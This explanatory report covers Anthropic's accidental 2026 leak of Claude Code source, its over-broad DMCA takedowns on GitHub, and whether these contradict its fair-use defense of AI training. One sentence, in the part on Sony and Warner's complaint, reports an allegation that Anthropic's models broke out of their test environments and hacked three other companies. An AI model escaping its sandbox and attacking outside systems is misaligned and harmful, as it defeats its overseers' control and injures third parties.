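# Anthropic's copyright claims over the leaked Claude Code and its fair-use defense of AI training

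## The leak and the copyright rules behind the dispute

Claude Code is the AI company Anthropic's programming assistant. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the tool's source code, the human-readable text of the program. Strangers copied it within hours, and the company invoked US copyright law to make GitHub, a code-sharing website, take copies down. By then, authors and music publishers had sued Anthropic for copying books and song lyrics without permission to train its AI models. Anthropic has argued in court that such copying is fair use, which US law allows without a license. Critics saw a contradiction because the company seemed to want stronger copyright protection for its own writing than for everyone else's. Whether that criticism holds depends on a few legal rules, which apply to programs, novels and songs alike, and on what each party copied and why.

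### How the code got out

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry where developers download software. Users normally receive only a processed version of the program, which computers can run but people can barely read. Version 2.1.88 also contained a source map, a debugging file that links the processed program back to the original code. Security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file on March 31 and announced it on X, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). The post drew millions of views. Within hours, people had saved the complete code to several GitHub repositories (project folders), which soon collected tens of thousands of stars and forks (linked copies made by other users).

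The leak exposed nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code, according to The Hacker News (2026). *The Claude Source Code Leak* (The Innovation Attorney, 2026) puts the number of files at 1,906. Reports differ on how the code was exposed. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, the source map pointed to a zip archive of the code on Anthropic's own cloud storage. The Innovation Attorney describes a 59.8-megabyte map from which anyone could rebuild the code directly. In both accounts, anyone who had downloaded the package could get the code. Anthropic has since withdrawn that version of the package.

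The leak exposed the harness, the software around an AI model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that at least some of Claude Code's abilities come from this layer rather than the underlying language model, so a competitor could study the harness to improve its own product. The files also contained switches for dozens of features that Anthropic had built but not yet released. Axios reported that one of these features lets the assistant keep working in the background while the user is idle. The leak did not include the Claude model's weights, the numbers produced by training that the model needs to run. Anthropic said that no sensitive customer data or credentials had leaked either.

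Anthropic called the episode "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach." Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, blamed a manual step in the release process, according to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*. Roy Paz, a researcher at the firm LayerX Security, told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards, which Anthropic denied. The leak was the second such accident, after an early version of Claude Code exposed its source code in February 2025.

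The way the code leaked helps explain why Anthropic turned to copyright. A company would ordinarily protect code like this as a trade secret, but the law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The Innovation Attorney argues that publishing the code on a public registry, for the second time in fourteen months, badly damages any trade-secret claim, and that the people who downloaded the package did not acquire it improperly. Copyright does not require secrecy. It protects an original work as soon as the author fixes it in a lasting form, and publishing the work does not end that protection.

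### What a copyright owner controls

Under the U.S. Code's *Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*, only the owner may reproduce a work, distribute copies of it to the public, or prepare derivative works, unless an exception such as fair use applies. Someone who posts a mirror (an unchanged copy) of the leaked code both reproduces and distributes it, as does someone who scans a novel and puts the file online.

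Copyright law puts computer programs and novels in the same category. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* protects "literary works," and the House committee that drafted the law explained that the term includes computer programs and does not require literary merit. Song lyrics are protected as part of musical works. Anthropic therefore appears to have the same rights in Claude Code that an author has in a book, at least in whatever parts of the code humans wrote.

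Those rights cover only expression, the particular way someone has written something, and not the underlying idea. Section 102(b) of the statute also excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation." Expression is harder to separate from method in a program than in a novel, because code is text that also does something. Responding to concern that copyright in programs might become ownership of methods, the House committee said that copyright covers the programmer's expression but not the processes and methods in the program. Under copyright law, then, anyone may write a coding assistant that keeps working while its user is away, but may not copy Anthropic's code to do it.

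The rule on derivative works governs some of the many cases between copying the original and starting afresh. A derivative work is a new work based on an existing one, and Congress's examples include translations, dramatizations, film versions and abridgments. A German translation of an English novel may not share a single sentence with the original, but the translator still needs the copyright owner's permission. The closest equivalent in software is a port, a version of a program in a different programming language. A Python rewrite of Claude Code appeared soon after the leak.

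Merely changing a work's format does not create a derivative work. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), a ruling in the authors' lawsuit against Anthropic, that scanning a printed book neither adds nor removes content, whereas a derivative work must contain some original authorship. Someone who does add original material gets copyright only in that addition, not in the older material, and gets no protection for any part of the new work that uses the older material unlawfully. The House committee remarked that people commonly misunderstand this rule, which matters to anyone who builds a new program from leaked code and hopes to own the result.

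### Fair use

Fair use is a defense. The owner first shows that someone copied protected expression, and the copier then has to justify it. Congress wrote four factors into the statute for judges to consider:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges ask here above all how transformative the use is, meaning how far it has a new purpose or character. A critic who quotes a novel in order to analyze it has a different purpose from the novelist; a firm that sells a copied program for the same job does not.
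2. The nature of the copyrighted work. A novel is closer to the core of copyright than a program, much of which has to be written as it is in order to function.
3. How much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was. A mirror of Claude Code takes everything, a book review perhaps a paragraph.
4. The effect of the use on the market for the original, or on its value. Lawyers call this market harm. A pirated ebook or a bootleg program can each cost the owner a sale.

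There is no formula for combining the four fair-use factors. In the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 107* (2008), the House committee explained that the "endless variety of situations" ruled out exact rules, and judges have weighed the factors case by case ever since. Outcomes are therefore hard to predict, and copying a whole work does not by itself determine whether the use is fair.

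Courts have found copying a whole work lawful in two older lines of cases, one about software and one about books. In *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, courts accepted that a company may copy a rival's entire program to find out how its unprotected, functional parts work. This is called intermediate copying, which means copying a whole work as a step towards a product that does not contain it. AI developers rely on these cases in comments collected in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). In the books example, Google scanned entire volumes from library collections, but its search tool gave readers information about the books and only short snippets of their text. A federal appeals court found the use transformative.

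In both examples, the court approved copying only for a particular purpose. Judges decide fair use one use at a time, so using the same work, or even the same copy, can be lawful for one purpose and unlawful for another. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023). Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Andy Warhol Found. for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), her agency licensed one of the photographs to *Vanity Fair* for a single use as an artist's reference. Andy Warhol used it to make the magazine's illustration and fifteen other prints and drawings. After Prince died, Warhol's foundation licensed one of the fifteen to a magazine.

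The justices considered only the later license, not whether Warhol had been entitled to make the picture decades earlier. They held that the license had substantially the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph, to illustrate a magazine story about Prince, so the first factor went against the foundation. The majority wrote that the "same copying may be fair when used for one purpose but not another," and Justice Gorsuch added that showing the same picture in a nonprofit museum might well have been fair.

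An older case involving the oil company Texaco is closer to how companies handle books and code. Texaco kept scientific journals in a central library, its researchers made photocopies for their own desks, and someone occasionally took a copy into the laboratory. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized the outcome, Texaco had paid for the library use, the desk copies infringed, and the laboratory copies were plausibly fair. A judge would likewise consider a programmer who downloads the leaked code to learn how the harness works separately from one who posts it for others to download, because the use is defined by what a person does with the work, not by their private intentions.

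### The copies behind a trained model

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of weights, which start as random numbers. During training, the model receives a passage of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or piece of a word represented as a number. The U.S. Copyright Office gives an example from *Pride and Prejudice*, in which the model must predict "people" after "There are few." The training software compares the model's prediction with Jane Austen's word, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. After an enormous number of these corrections across many texts, the model can produce sentences of its own.

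Copying begins well before any of that, when a developer acquires the texts by downloading them, licensing them or scanning them from paper. Each download or scan is a copy. Anthropic got some books from pirate sites and bought others in print and scanned them, and it stored both in what it called a "research library." Judge Alsup traced four further kinds of copy for each book that Anthropic picked for training. Engineers copied the book from the library into a training set. They made a second, cleaned version without page numbers, headers and other repeated text. They converted the cleaned version into tokens, which they copied repeatedly during training. Finally, the authors contended that the finished model held a "compressed" copy of the books, and the judge assumed this for the purposes of his ruling. Anthropic admitted that it would be impractical even to estimate the total number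 of copies.

Most of these steps need a legal justification. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that assembling a training set "clearly" involves the owner's right of reproduction, and that a developer who deletes the files afterwards has still made the copies. Few of the companies and scholars who commented disputed this. They disagreed about whether the model itself contains a copy. Some music publishers argued that the weights are a derivative work of everything in the training data, while technology groups replied that a model learns from its examples without containing them. The Office took a middle position, that the answer depends on whether the particular model has memorized a substantial amount of protected expression. That seems sensible, because a model can pick up grammar from a poem without storing the poem, but must hold it in some form if it can recite it without being given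 the text.

A finished model can make a further copy by reproducing a text for a user. The authors did not allege that this had happened with their books. In the music publishers' suit, Anthropic agreed to an order requiring it to maintain guardrails against infringing output.

Anthropic and the authors suing it disagreed before Judge Alsup about how many uses the copying involved. Anthropic argued that there was one, training language models, and that every earlier copy was a step towards it. The authors said there were at least two: building a permanent library of books, and training particular models on selections from it.

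## What Anthropic's takedown notices claimed

When copies of Claude Code spread on GitHub, Anthropic could get them removed without going to court. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, lets a copyright owner send a website a takedown notice, which is a sworn request to remove infringing material. The charge of inconsistency depends on what Anthropic claimed in its notice, because objecting to exact copies of a program is a much narrower position than objecting to anyone who learns from it.

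### How a takedown works

Congress gave websites a strong reason to comply with takedown notices. A site that stores its users' files can be liable for what they upload, and GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* puts the damages at up to $150,000 per infringement. The site can avoid that liability by promptly removing the material when a copyright owner complains in the proper form. GitHub checks that a notice meets the minimum legal requirements and leaves the merits of the claim to the parties and their lawyers.

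Section 512 of the copyright statute, printed in GovInfo's *Title 17*, requires the owner to identify the copyrighted work and the infringing material, give contact details and sign the notice. The owner must also state a good-faith belief that neither the copyright owner nor "the law" authorizes the use. The statute applies the penalty of perjury only to the claim that the sender may act for the owner. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* also requires the sender to swear that the information in the notice is accurate.

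If the copyright owner claims that only some files in a repository infringe, GitHub gives the user about one business day to remove them. If the owner claims that the entire repository infringes, GitHub disables it without that grace period.

GitHub normally leaves forks up unless the copyright owner names them, because another user may have changed the code or may be making fair use of it. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* explains that the company's system links a repository to its forks, so disabling one disables them all. GitHub has to split this network to keep the unnamed forks available.

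For networks of more than 100 repositories, GitHub may skip that work and disable the whole network. The owner must first review a representative number of forks and state, under the same oath, that most or all of them infringe as much as the original.

A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice. In it, the user swears to a good-faith belief that the site removed the material by mistake or misidentification, gives a name and address, and accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court. The site must then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner sues first. A developer can therefore lose a lawful fork for two weeks or more without a judge having reviewed the claim.

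### The notice of March 31, 2026

Anthropic's notice named the repository nirholas/claude-code, which held the leaked source. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), the company's intellectual-property counsel claimed that the whole repository infringed and that most of its forks did so to the same extent. GitHub applied its rule for large networks and disabled more than 8,100 repositories.

Many of the targeted repositories contained no leaked code. Anthropic also keeps a public Claude Code repository on GitHub, and developers who had forked it received takedown emails. The programmer known as Theo had used his fork only to propose an edit to a skill, a set of instructions for the assistant. Another developer, Daniel San, had a fork containing only skills, examples and documentation.

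Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that this "was not intentional" and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it. Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reports that his colleague Thariq Shihipar called it "a communication mistake." According to a company spokesperson quoted in Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Counters Massive Code Leak with 8000 Copyright Takedowns*, the leaked copy that Anthropic had named belonged to the same fork network as its own public repository, so GitHub disabled more than Anthropic intended.

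PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports that Anthropic then withdrew most of the claim, limiting it to one repository and 96 forks that the original notice had listed by address. GitHub restored the rest. The spokesperson mentioned only "the one repo we named," probably meaning that repository and its listed forks.

A single notice took down 8,100 repositories. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, mistakenly wrote that Anthropic had submitted 8,100 notices, and Heise's *Claude Code Leak* repeated the figure. That many notices from Anthropic alone is unlikely, since Jenkins also reports that GitHub recorded only 2,661 takedown notices in all of 2025, affecting 47,288 repositories.

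The other error is to count all 8,100 repositories as copies of the leak. The Innovation Attorney describes the code as mirrored across more than 8,100 repositories, and the headline of Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026) contains the same error. After the retraction, Anthropic was claiming only 97 repositories, about 1.2 percent of the total, so the first takedown was far too broad. People also posted the code outside this network, so the 97 don't include every mirror.

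### The notices of March 2025

After Claude Code's source was first exposed in February 2025, Anthropic sent GitHub two notices, which GitHub published in its public archive under the date March 10, 2025. In both, Anthropic indicated that it was resubmitting the complaint after GitHub asked for changes.

In one notice, Anthropic (2025) reported a repository called dnakov/claude-code and listed more than 180 forks. The notice included the sentence about a representative number of forks, and GitHub disabled the entire network of 438 repositories. At least one listed fork had a name suggesting that its owner was analyzing the code, a purpose that can weigh towards fair use. For that reason, GitHub advises copyright owners to consider each use of code separately.

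The other notice concerned OpenAGI, a modified coding assistant built from Anthropic's code. Anthropic (2025) quoted the developer's description of the project, which said that the TypeScript code came from the official Claude Code package and that users no longer had to log in. GitHub disabled 15 repositories. Anthropic has therefore not limited its notices to unchanged copies, although OpenAGI, by its developer's account, still contained Anthropic's code.

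The OpenAGI notice also helps explain the 2026 mistake. Anthropic listed only 11 forks in that notice, far below the threshold of 100, yet it included the sentence about a representative number of forks, which may have been part of the company's standard text. In 2026 the 96 listed forks and their parent also came to fewer than 100 repositories, so Anthropic did not need the sentence to have them removed. But the named repository belonged to the same network as thousands of ordinary forks, so the sentence gave GitHub grounds to disable all of them. This explanation is an inference, but it fits Shihipar's description of a communication mistake.

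Both 2025 notices contain the statement "I have taken fair use into consideration." GitHub requires every complainant to use those words, so they don't show how long Anthropic's lawyers thought about the question. But by including them, Anthropic told GitHub that it had considered whether the law allowed these copies and believed that it did not. Anthropic did not claim the methods behind Claude Code in either notice, or object to anyone reading the code and writing a different program.

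### Why the form mentions fair use

The requirement to consider fair use comes from a dispute over a home video. In 2007 Stephanie Lenz uploaded 29 seconds of her young children dancing in the kitchen to Prince's song "Let's Go Crazy." Universal Music, which managed Prince's publishing rights, had an assistant in its legal department search YouTube for his songs. The assistant's guidelines did not mention fair use. He decided that the song was the focus of Lenz's video and added the video to a takedown notice covering more than 200 others. YouTube removed the video and put it back about six weeks later, after Lenz sent two counter-notices. She sued Universal for misrepresentation.

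In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, Universal argued that fair use merely excuses an infringement, so a copyright owner need not consider it before sending a takedown notice. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed in an opinion it amended in 2016. The court reasoned that because Congress wrote that a fair use "is not an infringement," the law authorizes such a use, and an owner cannot honestly claim otherwise without first considering fair use.

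The judges did not decide how much consideration of fair use is enough. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2016) pointed out that the amended ruling does not require owners to do a searching and intensive analysis. The majority left it to a jury to decide whether Universal's review of the video sufficed. Judge Milan Smith would have ruled for Lenz without a jury. He reasoned that a company that knows it has not considered fair use also knows it has no basis for its statement.

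### Was the overreach unlawful?

Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called the 2026 takedowns "DMCA abuse" and wrote that it is "neither OK, nor legal" to file a takedown over material that doesn't infringe copyright. The procedure is indeed only for infringing material, but a mistaken notice does not by itself make the sender liable.

Under section 512(f), a sender owes damages if it "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing and the website relies on that claim in removing the material. In the Ninth Circuit, a sender who makes an honest mistake is not liable, even if the mistake was unreasonable. The injured user has to show that the sender actually knew the claim was false, or was willfully blind, meaning that the sender believed it was probably false and deliberately avoided finding out.

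Developers who lost their forks in 2026 could meet some of these conditions. GitHub relied on the notice, and the developers would not need to prove a financial loss because the Ninth Circuit allows nominal damages, a token sum. They could also argue that the sentence about the forks was false, since Anthropic eventually claimed only 97 of about 8,100 repositories. Anthropic could answer that it meant the forks of the named repository, most of which may well have contained the leaked code.

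It is harder to prove that Anthropic knew its claim was false. Anthropic had nothing to gain by removing forks of its own public project, and it withdrew the claim soon after developers complained. Both facts suggest carelessness rather than a deliberate falsehood.

The critics' best argument concerns the review Anthropic said it had done. If only a small share of the network held leaked code, anyone who sampled it fairly would have found harmless forks almost immediately. Either the signer looked only at forks of the leaked copy, or did not really review a sample. In the second case, the signer would have known that the statement about the review was false. The law firm Perkins Coie warned in *District Court Decision Indicates Liability for Erroneous DMCA Takedowns* (2024) that courts can infer knowledge from "head in the sand" business practices.

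A recent case gives that argument some support. Sosa sued over a takedown of his video, which Warner Brothers had said infringed its film *The Batman*. In May 2026 a federal court in California let his claim proceed because he had adequately alleged that the video did not contain the infringement. The court wrote that this "would have been obvious to anyone viewing Sosa's video." Law professor Eric Goldman reports the ruling in an update to his article *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* (2025). A developer whose fork held only documentation could make a similar point. So far, however, the ruling only allows Sosa to gather evidence, and the question of what Warner Brothers believed remains open.

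Most claimants do not get that far. *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive* (Goldman, 2026) lists dozens of attempts, most of which failed. In September 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts set a similarly low bar for senders. A public-access television station had used takedown notices against volunteer journalists who posted clips of city meetings. The court held that it was enough for the station's employee to have read about fair use and watched a short video explaining it. The law does not demand "a perfect or even reasonable fair use analysis," according to the ruling as quoted by EFF, a digital-rights group that represents the journalists and plans to appeal.

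On the public evidence, Anthropic's first notice was careless and harmed people who had done nothing wrong, but it probably did not break section 512(f). The section also would not help someone who doubts that Anthropic owns code that Claude largely wrote, because a California court held, in the washing-machine case that Goldman discusses, that section 512(f) does not cover false claims of authorship or ownership. A sender who lies about ownership could in theory be prosecuted for perjury, but according to Goldman, no sender ever has been.

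### Why Anthropic used copyright

Only a copyright claim could get the code off GitHub within a day, because GitHub's DMCA procedure accepts only copyright complaints. The owner of a trade secret would normally need a court order to have it removed, and Anthropic had already weakened any trade secret claim by publishing the code itself.

Patent law protects inventions, including some methods that software carries out, so a patent could in principle have covered a program that works like Claude Code but shares none of its code. But a company must apply for a patent, describe the invention publicly and wait for an examiner to approve it, whereas any copyright in the code arose without these steps.

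Copyright gave Anthropic little power over what people had learned from the leak. The Innovation Attorney notes that the code had also reached decentralized platforms, which no single takedown procedure can clear. Anthropic did not include the Python rewrite, Claw-Code, in its narrowed takedown, and Jenkins still found it on GitHub at the end of April. The omission doesn't show whether the company considered the rewrite lawful or merely a poor target.

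As of December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have sued anyone over the leaked code, and no developer appears to have sued over a lost fork. No judge has therefore ruled on whether a mirror of Claude Code could be fair use. If someone who posted a mirror had filed a counter-notice, Anthropic would have had to sue or let GitHub restore the code. The copyright cases in the news were against Anthropic. *Sony and Warner sue Anthropic for 'blatant violation' of copyright law* (Chen, 2026) reported that two more music publishing groups sued the company in August, alleging thousands of infringements.

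## The argument that Anthropic contradicts itself

Critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy almost immediately after the takedowns. TechRadar's *'The irony is rich'* reported the notices and reminded readers that Anthropic had to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. The headline quoted Reddit users, some of whom also called AI bots "plagiarism machines." On April 3, 2026, Landymore wrote in *Anthropic Suddenly Cares Intensely About Intellectual Property* that the AI industry acts as if it were above copyright law except when that law protects its own interests.

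The facts about the books are mostly accurate. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) repeats Judge Alsup's findings from the authors' case. Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann downloaded at least five million books from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen) in June 2021, and a year later the company downloaded another two million from a similar site, Pirate Library Mirror.

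TechRadar also wrote that the pirated books were used in Claude's training, which is partly in dispute. Anthropic denies that it trained any commercial Claude model on books from those two sites. PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026) describes a court filing in which the company says it stopped a training run to remove those books. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music answer that the denial depends on a narrow definition of training, because at least one commercial Claude model was trained on text from a research model that had itself been trained on the pirated books. They also say Anthropic has admitted training on Books3, a different collection, knowing that it contained at least 183,000 pirated books. Anthropic clearly pirated books to develop AI, but it is less clear how much the LibGen books shaped the Claude that customers use.

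### Three accusations in one

Critics of the takedowns tend to conflate three accusations: that Anthropic applies a moral double standard, that its legal positions contradict each other, and that it has a conflict of interest when it argues about what copyright law should be. Each accusation needs different evidence, and one could be true without the others.

A company that holds others to a rule it excuses itself from has a moral double standard, even if it has made no legal error. Landymore grants that the takedown request was "certainly within Anthropic's right" but objects to it because the company has presented itself as the ethical, responsible company in its industry.

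The music publishers made the same argument in October 2023, more than two years before the leak. Concord Music Group's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), which opened the first music lawsuit against Anthropic, states that "[j]ust as Anthropic does not want its code taken without its authorization," copyright owners don't want their works exploited without permission. The publishers called it "unfathomable" that Anthropic should treat itself as exempt from rules it claims to embrace.

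The evidence for a double standard is fairly strong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted that the company could have bought the books from many places, according to court findings that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music quote. It pirated them instead to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog." When its own Claude Code leaked, Anthropic made copyright claims within a day.

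Authors had no remedy as quick as a takedown notice. The takedown procedure applies to copies that people post on a website, and Anthropic kept its pirated books in private storage, where no author could see them. The downloads began in 2021, and the authors sued in 2024. This counts against Anthropic only if downloading a stranger's novel and posting a company's code are similar enough to fall under the same moral rule, which a defender of the company could well deny.

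A contradiction between Anthropic's legal positions is harder to prove, because a critic has to show that they cannot both be correct under the law. Judges decide fair use separately for each use, so Anthropic's training may be fair use while copying the leaked Claude Code is not. The critic has to find a rule that Anthropic needs for its own defense and that would also defeat its takedown.

One reader on Slashdot thought the AI-assisted rewrites of Claude Code supplied such a rule. The reader wrote that if Anthropic argues that rewriting code with AI "doesn't wash away restrictions," it is also arguing that its own software is illegal. Another reader replied that Anthropic would only be saying that people can use its software to break the law, as they can almost anything. The blogger galratner, in *Anthropic's Spectacular Hypocrisy on Code, Copyright, and the Public Domain*, credits a similar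 argument to the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz and concludes that Anthropic's best move is to leave the rewrites alone. Anthropic did leave the Python rewrite out of its narrowed takedown, so it has not taken the position that these critics say would contradict its defense of AI training. Their argument also works only if rewriting a program and training a model on text are the same kind of act.

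The conflict of interest is the easiest of the three to establish. Anthropic gains from weak copyright when it trains on other people's text and from strong copyright when it sells its own software. In a filing in the music publishers' case, quoted by PYMNTS, the company argued that copyright exists mainly "to serve the public" and that owners should not be able to "veto" a technology like Claude. A takedown notice is also an owner's veto, but it blocks particular copies rather than a whole technology.

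In the same blog post, galratner lists four things that Anthropic supposedly wants at once:

- training on copyrighted material is fair use;
- the output of AI models can have copyright;
- accidental publication does not affect the company's rights;
- rewriting its code with AI tools is infringement.

The post claims that nobody can have all four, but its case for a contradiction is weak. Training could be fair use while a leaked program keeps its copyright, and Anthropic does not claim in the published takedown notices that an independent rewrite infringes. The list is more useful for showing which rules would suit the company, and therefore why its statements about the public good deserve checking.

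The same caution applies to those suing Anthropic. They also have an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make any of these parties wrong about the law. Universal, one of the publishers in the 2023 case, uses AI in its business, according to Concord Music Group's complaint. Sony and Warner Chappell have made agreements with AI companies whose platforms compete with Anthropic's.

### James Ball's argument

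James Ball, a journalist and a fellow at Tech Policy Press, made the most careful version of the charge two weeks after the leak. *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* (Ball, 2026) begins by conceding that there is "no intrinsic irony or hypocrisy" in a company alleging infringement in one dispute and denying it in another. He points out that music companies and artists do this fairly often, and that few people think defending one copyright suit makes them morally unfit to bring another.

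Ball objects to something more specific, which is what Anthropic argued about pirated sources. His reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. Anthropic downloaded pirated books and built an internal library from them, which helped it develop its AI models.
2. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors' lawsuit, the company argued that the piracy should not matter if it would eventually put the books to a transformative use.
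3. After the leak, Anthropic used a DMCA notice to get its own code taken offline, or at least to slow its spread.
4. Rival companies could use the leaked code to improve their own products.
5. Copyright protects code only as written, so studying someone's code and then writing something similar is generally lawful.
6. If the argument in step 2 is right, a rival's copy of the leaked code should be judged by what the rival finally does with it, and not by the fact that it came from a leak.
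7. Anthropic's takedown therefore conflicts, to some degree, with what it argued in court.

Ball never states step 6, but he needs it to get from the books to the code.

Steps 1 and 3 are facts. Step 5 is a broadly correct statement of law, but Ball overstates it when he writes that copyright ceases to apply once someone changes the order of operations, as a writer might reword a paragraph. The owner's right over derivative works can still cover such changes.

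The argument depends mostly on step 2, which interprets a court brief. Ball quotes Judge Alsup rather than the brief itself. Alsup wrote that Anthropic's "sweeping rule" would leave an AI company "free to pirate copyrighted materials" without ever accounting for whether it had used them only for a fair use. He was rejecting the rule and describing what he thought it would lead to. That makes his account good evidence of what Anthropic was asking for, but a lawyer for the company would want to check the brief's own wording.

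Step 4 is a prediction. Ball says rivals could "in theory" compare the leaked code with their own and close the gap with Claude, or even overtake it. That is plausible, but he does not name a company that has done so.

His conclusion is more guarded than his headline. He writes that the takedown "does at least somewhat contradict" the argument about pirated sources, "especially if" Anthropic later acts against companies that use the leaked material to improve their own models.

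That condition is important because Anthropic had a different role in each dispute. In the book case, it downloaded copies that LibGen offered. On GitHub, it acted against people who were offering copies, as LibGen had, and Ball does not suggest that Anthropic ever defended LibGen's operators. A rival that quietly downloaded the code and trained a model on it would be in the position Anthropic was in with the books. If Anthropic sued that rival over the download, it would come close to a real contradiction, because its lawyers would have to explain why the final use excuses taking a pirated novel but not a leaked program.

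Anthropic does not appear to have brought such a suit. Its closest action was a 2025 notice against the modified assistant OpenAGI, but this does not meet Ball's condition because OpenAGI's developer was publishing Anthropic's code, not learning from it in private.

However, the difference between downloading copies and offering them may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic got the pirated books through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which a user who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music allege that the company therefore distributed the books as well as copying them, and that each book probably spread thousands of times. If they can prove this, Anthropic distributed authors' work in roughly the way the mirrors distributed Claude Code. That would greatly strengthen the accusation of a double standard, but it would show a legal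 contradiction only if the company also defended the uploading as fair use.

Anthropic has held both positions all along, so Ball overreaches when he writes that its stance on copyright "seems to have changed" and that necessity has forced it close to the opposite of its position in court. The company sent its first notices about Claude Code in March 2025, while it was fighting both the authors and the music publishers. PayAuthors reports that in August 2026, months after the leak, Anthropic asked a court to declare that its copying of a book by Daniel Gilbert, an author who had opted out of the settlement, was fair use. In a way this is worse for the company, because it can't explain any inconsistency as a change of mind. But it also suggests that its lawyers see no conflict between the two positions. In *AI Code Leak Exposes the Fault Lines of Copyright*, Freire finds a tension but no formal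 inconsistency.

Ball's argument can support little more than "at least somewhat." It shows that Anthropic asked for generous treatment of its own copying from an illicit source, and that the same treatment would protect some of the people who wanted the leaked code. It doesn't show that this treatment would protect someone who posts the whole program for anyone to download. Ball also asks whether code that Claude largely wrote can have a copyright owner at all. That is a separate objection to the takedown, because it doesn't depend on Anthropic having pirated books.

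Ball discloses that two of his books fall within the authors' settlement. It pays about $3,000 per work, so he could receive about $6,000 before any deductions. The parties had agreed to the settlement before he wrote the article, and his argument would not increase the payment.

### What authors and publishers want Anthropic to give up

The leak plays little part in the main court filings by authors' and publishers' groups. Two coalitions filed briefs supporting the music publishers on March 30, 2026, one day before the code leaked. The Association of American Publishers, the Authors Guild and two other bodies signed one of them, according to STM, the scientific publishers' association, which also signed. The Recording Industry Association of America and seven other music groups filed the other, which Music Business Worldwide's *RIAA, NMPA, and more file amicus brief backing UMG, Concord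 and ABKCO* describes as urging the court to reject the fair-use defense.

Sony and Warner Chappell make no argument based on the leaked code or the takedowns, even though they sued on August 28, five months after the leak. Part of their complaint says that Anthropic fails to live up to its image as the "ethical AI company." It cites a safety commitment that the company dropped and an incident in which its AI models broke out of their test environments and hacked three other companies.

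They give no reason, but the obvious one is that music publishers don't object to takedown notices. In the 2023 complaint, Concord Music Group and the other publishers insisted that a work's presence online does not make it "free for the taking." The same principle applies to leaked source code, so by the publishers' reasoning Anthropic was entitled to have the mirrors removed, but should give up its claim that it may copy lyrics and books without asking.

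In practice, they want Anthropic to pay for licenses. The brief that the Authors Guild joined argues that training on the works is not transformative and interferes with the licensing agreements copyright holders are signing with technology companies, according to Publishers Weekly's *Publishers, Media Groups Back Concord Music Group's Suit Against Anthropic* (2026). Umair Kazi, the Guild's policy director, says in WNYC's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that a license can also restrict how a work appears in a chatbot's answers. For instance, an author might permit training and nothing else.

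The demands in the latest music suit go further. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music say that Anthropic could immediately remove all their lyrics from its training data and library, and they ask for a permanent injunction and up to $150,000 for each work infringed. Ball's argument concerns only the pirated copies, but the publishers also allege infringements that don't involve pirate sites: copying lyrics from licensed websites, scanning second-hand songbooks that Anthropic had bought, and generating new lyrics that compete with existing songs.

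The novelist and blogger Cory Doctorow also sees the irony but wants the opposite remedy. In Pluralistic's *It's extremely good that Claude's source-code leaked*, he calls Anthropic's use of copyright complaints "darkly hilarious," given its claimed right to train on any information it can find. He would drop the takedowns and keep copyright weak enough for people to study a program this important. He compares the case to that of Diebold, a voting-machine maker that sent thousands of takedown notices in 2003 to suppress leaked memos about flaws in its products.

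Doctorow also doubts that a new right to control AI training would help writers much, because media companies would collect the license fees and keep most of the money. He points instead to the Hollywood writers' strike, in which screenwriters won protections against AI by bargaining collectively, without any change to copyright law.

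## The replies to the charge

Anthropic does not appear to have publicly answered the charge that its takedowns contradict its fair-use defense. Others have, though not always to defend the company.

### What Anthropic has said

After the leak, Anthropic publicly addressed how the code got out and why the takedown affected so many repositories. In its reported statements, it did not discuss whether a company that trains on other people's work without permission should make copyright claims of its own.

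Three weeks after the leak, Konnath (2026) reported in *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight* that Anthropic had asked a federal judge in California to find its training transformative. The company compared Claude's learning to the way people read works and internalize their themes.

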